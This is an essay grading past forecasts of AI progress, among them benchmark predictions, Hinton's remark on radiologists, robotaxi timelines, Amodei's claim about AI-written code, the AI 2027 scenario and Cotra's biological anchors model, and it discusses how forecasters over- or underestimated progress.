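The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even the progress they predicted surprisingly fast. But the size of their error was partly due to luck. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, in the last days of the forecast period. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so if Google had waited a week, their forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. On the fourth benchmark, which tests robustness, AI did slightly worse than the forecasters predicted.

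In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school students. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. On the Brier scale, where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have given the outcome about 22 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

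The tournament also included questions on three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Over all four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups' probabilities were too low, though those of the experts, who knew more about AI, were closer. But the four errors were not independent, because the same few advances in language models raised all four results. Anyone who didn't foresee those advances was bound to be wrong on every question.

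The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, who could learn from the tournament's result. The panel's median forecasts have again been too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and for METR's 80% time horizon. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Gary Marcus's best-known claim is harder to grade. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", his March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, gave no date by which progress would stop and no measure for judging whether it had. GPT-4 came out a year later and was a large improvement, so the title was badly wrong if read as a forecast of the next models. Marcus can fairly say that much of the essay was about reliability, and models do still make things up, but this defence would be more convincing if the essay had named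 an error rate.

His later forecasts have been more specific and have turned out better. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at GPT-4's level but no massive advance, along with price wars, modest profits and no robust solution to models inventing facts. Most of this happened. Whether there was a massive advance depends on how much weight one gives to o1, which OpenAI released that September and which looks more important now than it did then. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, though people could still disagree about which discoveries meet that standard.

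### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He added that any bet between them should be on verifiable predictions rather than on which of them an audience preferred.

Alexander's reply reviewed Pinker's earlier statements. By Alexander's account, Pinker had doubted at each generation of GPT models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the argument was about questions that GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to fix such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that a chatbot could not work out that a person alive in the morning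 and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

GPT-4 could add two and one, so Alexander was right about the trophy question. Other respected thinkers had shared Pinker's view, however. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were also more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

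Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement is harder to judge because he gave no date or unit. He was wrong by METR's time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially since then, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in close to a straight line. Readers will probably still count his forecast as a miss, because he doubted that the models would stop making silly mistakes and become far more capable.

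Pinker describes his main contribution differently, as the argument that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The argument includes no prediction about benchmark scores, so no score can refute it. Alexander answers that abilities are correlated in practice. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, and argues, without giving a date, that a system which keeps improving will eventually pass people even at the things it does relatively badly.

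Pinker has also admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of coverage by The Decoder.

In 2022 Alexander put a forecast of his own to a proper test. He bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, one of them a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak. Three months later he too eagerly claimed victory, then withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures did not meet the terms. By 2025 a newer OpenAI model drew the scenes correctly, and he won the bet within the deadline.

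### Radiologists, driverless cars and code

The standard example on the other side is Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, but people usually leave that out when they quote him.

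Hinton made a forecast about capability and based career advice on it. The advice was plainly bad. In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 radiology training places, a record, and had trouble filling vacancies for radiologists. The forecast is harder to judge because he didn't say how to test it. Within a couple of years, some systems matched radiologists at spotting certain conditions on particular sets of images. But they often did worse on images from other hospitals, and reading scans takes up only part of a radiologist's day. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. Even his longer deadline passed in November 2026 with radiologists still in demand.

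Forecasts of driverless cars were more precise but less accurate, and the companies that set the boldest dates missed them by years. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla didn't start carrying paying passengers until June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front seat. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but it gave up on its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was selling about 250,000 rides a week in a few cities.

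Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant, and listeners took him to mean everybody's. On that reading, his first forecast was far too high. Google, which builds its own AI and uses it heavily, reported in autumn 2025 that AI generated nearly half of its new code.

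In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true "within Anthropic" and at a number of companies it worked with. This claim is much narrower than the original and still hard to confirm. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. That is compatible with 90%, but a company that had passed 90% eight months earlier would probably have given the higher figure. The two figures may also measure different things, since much AI-written code is never merged. The prediction was too early for the industry and roughly right, perhaps a little early, for Anthropic. Amodei hedged the second half, "essentially all", with "may", and it had not happened in the industry at large by March 2026.

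None of this is strong evidence of how useful the code was. Amodei also said at the time that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, but most headlines left that out.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is unusual among believers' forecasts because it made numerical predictions and its authors later checked them. In early 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with events and found that the quantities they could measure had typically moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged that most of its descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule.

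In the scenario, the best AI agents scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by the middle of 2025. The best actual models scored about 75% that August and didn't pass 80% until November. Believers were too optimistic about this benchmark, which may surprise readers who know only about the MATH and olympiad forecasts.

In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. But the authors' later grades have put the pace above 65%. Mowshowitz goes further and interprets METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that reality is several months ahead of the scenario.

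Mowshowitz may be right, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to show it. In the scenario, AI doubles the leading company's pace of algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026 and triples it in January 2027. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Better algorithms are only one source of improvement, so doubling the overall pace should require more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, which favours Mowshowitz. However, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3, which would put Anthropic behind the scenario. METR also examined only Anthropic, and nobody has a comparable estimate for its competitors.

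The events that made the scenario famous are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes its account of an AI exterminating humanity in 2030 and remarks that 2027 was about six weeks away at the time of writing. Pinker also reports that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The difference between the mode and the median matters for scoring. The mode is the single most likely year. When the possible dates stretch far into the future, it can come well before the median and still have a low probability. Suppose a forecast gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year. If nothing happens in 2027, the Brier score for that year is 0.04, which is good. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count only mildly against the AI 2027 forecasters' stated probabilities, but heavily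 against the impression given by the title they chose.

### An extrapolation with dates on it

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" in September 2025. He compared people who saw AI's mistakes and concluded that it would never matter much with those who had dismissed Covid-19 while case numbers were still small. Then he extended two trends and wrote down what they implied:

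- AI would work autonomously for a full day of eight hours by mid-2026.
- At least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026.
- Models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

The first trend was METR's time horizon. GPT-5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take 1.8 more doublings. That would happen in late August 2026 at seven months per doubling, or in March at four months. The mid-2026 forecast therefore implied progress a little faster than the long-run trend.

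The forecast came true. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April, with the low end of its interval above eight hours. Part of the gain came from METR's switch to a new set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If the switch raised the other two estimates by the same proportion, Opus 4.6 would have had about 7.7 hours on the old set and Mythos about 11, so the forecast would still have come true in time.

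That verdict is based on a 50% success rate. At 80%, Mythos managed tasks of about four hours. "Work autonomously for a full day" also suggests more than METR measures, because the eight hours are the time a person would need for a tidy, automatically scored task. A manager who read the forecast in 2025 and expected to leave an AI alone with a day's work could reasonably feel misled. But Schrittwieser was right by METR's chart, which he had named as his measure.

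The second prediction can't be scored yet because its deadline is the end of 2026, and people will disagree about it even then. Schrittwieser based it on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals from 44 occupations compare an AI's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. When he wrote, the best model won or tied about 48% of the time. By December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2, so on this measure AI reached parity a year early.

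The answer is different on other measures. On the benchmark of real freelance projects, the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's in 16.1% of cases. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for employees on the tasks it tried. In GDPval, the model gets complete instructions and has to produce one finished product, while a freelance project leaves more for the worker to figure out. The forecast did not specify which kind of work would count, so both a yes and a no will be defensible on 31 December.

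### Dates that moved

Forecasts with distant deadlines can't be scored at all, but forecasters revise them, and the revisions are informative.

| Forecast | First date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, transformative AI (median) | 2050, given in 2020 | 2040, given in 2022 |
| Survey of AI researchers, AI better than people at every task (50% chance) | 2060, given in 2022 | 2047, given in 2023 |
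| Metaculus, first general AI (median) | about 50 years away, in 2020 | 2031, given in December 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, strong AGI (median) | 2028, given in April 2025 | 2030, given in November 2025 |

Each row uses a different definition, so dates can be compared only within a row. Up to 2024, the forecasts shifted by large amounts, nearly always toward earlier dates. Since then they have shifted in both directions. The Metaculus forecast, which pools predictions from the website's users, had moved from 2031 to October 2032 by July 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026, after the time horizons METR measures had grown faster than the project expected.

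Forecasters need to make such revisions to account for new information, though people often mock them for it. But a long run of revisions in one direction is suspicious. Someone who expects to say 2040 in two years' time has no good reason to say 2050 today, so revisions should be about as likely to move a forecast later as earlier. By this test, forecasters were slow to respond to what was happening from 2020 to 2023. Forecasts made since then look better, though two years is a short period to judge by.

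Cotra's forecast shows how one input can move a date by decades. Her biological anchors model, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, worked in three steps:

1. Estimate the compute needed to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons with biology such as the calculation a human brain does while growing up.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, how fast chips get cheaper and how fast spending grows.
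3. Find the year in which somebody can afford it.

She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The only real study available, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, had found that it halved every 16 months, but the study covered image recognition, and she assumed a slower pace to be cautious. Epoch AI later estimated that the compute needed for language models falls by a factor of three each year.

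| Source of the estimate | Compute needed halves every | Gain from algorithms in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (midpoint) | 30 months | 4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 13 times |
| Epoch AI | 7.6 months | 243 times |

Within five years, the assumption was too low by a factor of about 60. In 2026, Alexander put most of the blame on this number and thought the rest of the model had held up fairly well. He added that rounding the study's figure up would not have made the forecast accurate, because the study was so far off.

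One critic suspects that Cotra settled on 2050 because respectable people could accept that date in 2020, and that if she had used a different value for algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to offset it. He notes that her 2022 update made five or so changes, none of which was just a faster rate of algorithmic progress, and that she attributed them to more thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander considered this explanation and came to find it less likely, because Cotra had only one study to go on and so had little room to choose. It is hard to see what evidence could settle whether she had such an unconscious motive.

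Both of them assume that 2050 was too late. It may well have been, but her forecast about algorithms is the only one of hers that anyone can check so far. If progress stalled next year, 2050 might look like a good forecast.

### Low on tests, high on everything else?

A popular reading of this record is that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its practical effects. MATH, the olympiad and the expert panel fit the first claim, and radiology, robotaxis and Amodei's 90% forecast fit the second. A sensible explanation is that developers work directly on a benchmark once it becomes well known, while a hospital or taxi service needs the last few percentage points of reliability and the agreement of regulators, insurers and customers.

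The two kinds of forecast are hard to compare because different people made them. Most of the low forecasts come from tournaments and panels, whose members had no stake in AI and often no background in it, while most of the high ones come from people who build or sell AI. Perhaps outsiders underestimate the pace of change in every field and insiders overestimate it, and the subject of the forecast matters less than it seems.

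A few cases separate the two explanations. *AI 2027*, written by believers, predicted too high a score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a skeptic who publishes dated predictions and grades them every year, wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened one to everybody in San Francisco in June 2024. Both errors are in the direction one would expect if the forecaster's outlook mattered more than whether the forecast was about a test or a deployment.

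Revenue is another exception. At the start of 2025, the forecasting project AI Digest asked several hundred people about the year ahead. Their median forecasts for most benchmarks were close to the results, but the same people underestimated revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended the year with combined revenue of roughly $30 billion at an annual rate, about twice what the respondents had expected.

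The record supports only a narrower version of the popular view. Forecasts that AI would replace the people in an occupation, or take over nearly all of some activity, have mostly been too early, sometimes by a decade, but forecasts of how much people would pay for AI have not. From 2021 to 2023, general forecasters clearly tended to predict benchmark scores that were too low. This bias is weaker among people who follow AI closely, and absent or reversed among some believers.

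Even this conclusion rests on a small and badly chosen sample. People remember Hinton's remark because it was vivid and wrong, and few could name an accurate but unexciting AI forecast from 2016. Opponents also choose most of the examples. Alexander picked Pinker's quotations, and skeptics keep quoting Hinton. Tournaments avoid this by fixing their questions in advance, but their organisers tend to pick benchmarks on which AI still does badly, and low scores have more room to surprise people by rising than by falling.

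Sweeping verdicts on forecasts are as hard to check as the vaguest forecasts. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock's claim that the predictions of people who warn of AI catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock complains that events keep departing from the course these people imagined, but the passage gives no prediction, date or measure to check.

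Forecasters also learn that a vague claim is less likely to embarrass them than an exact one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that the ridicule is what stings, and that he might be wisest to refuse to forecast at all instead of letting people talk him into predictions he later regrets. Anyone who follows that policy will have no wrong forecasts on record. Musk, Schrittwieser and Brooks are easy to grade because they gave dates, so a comparison of the two sides that counts only known errors will most disadvantage people who gave dates.
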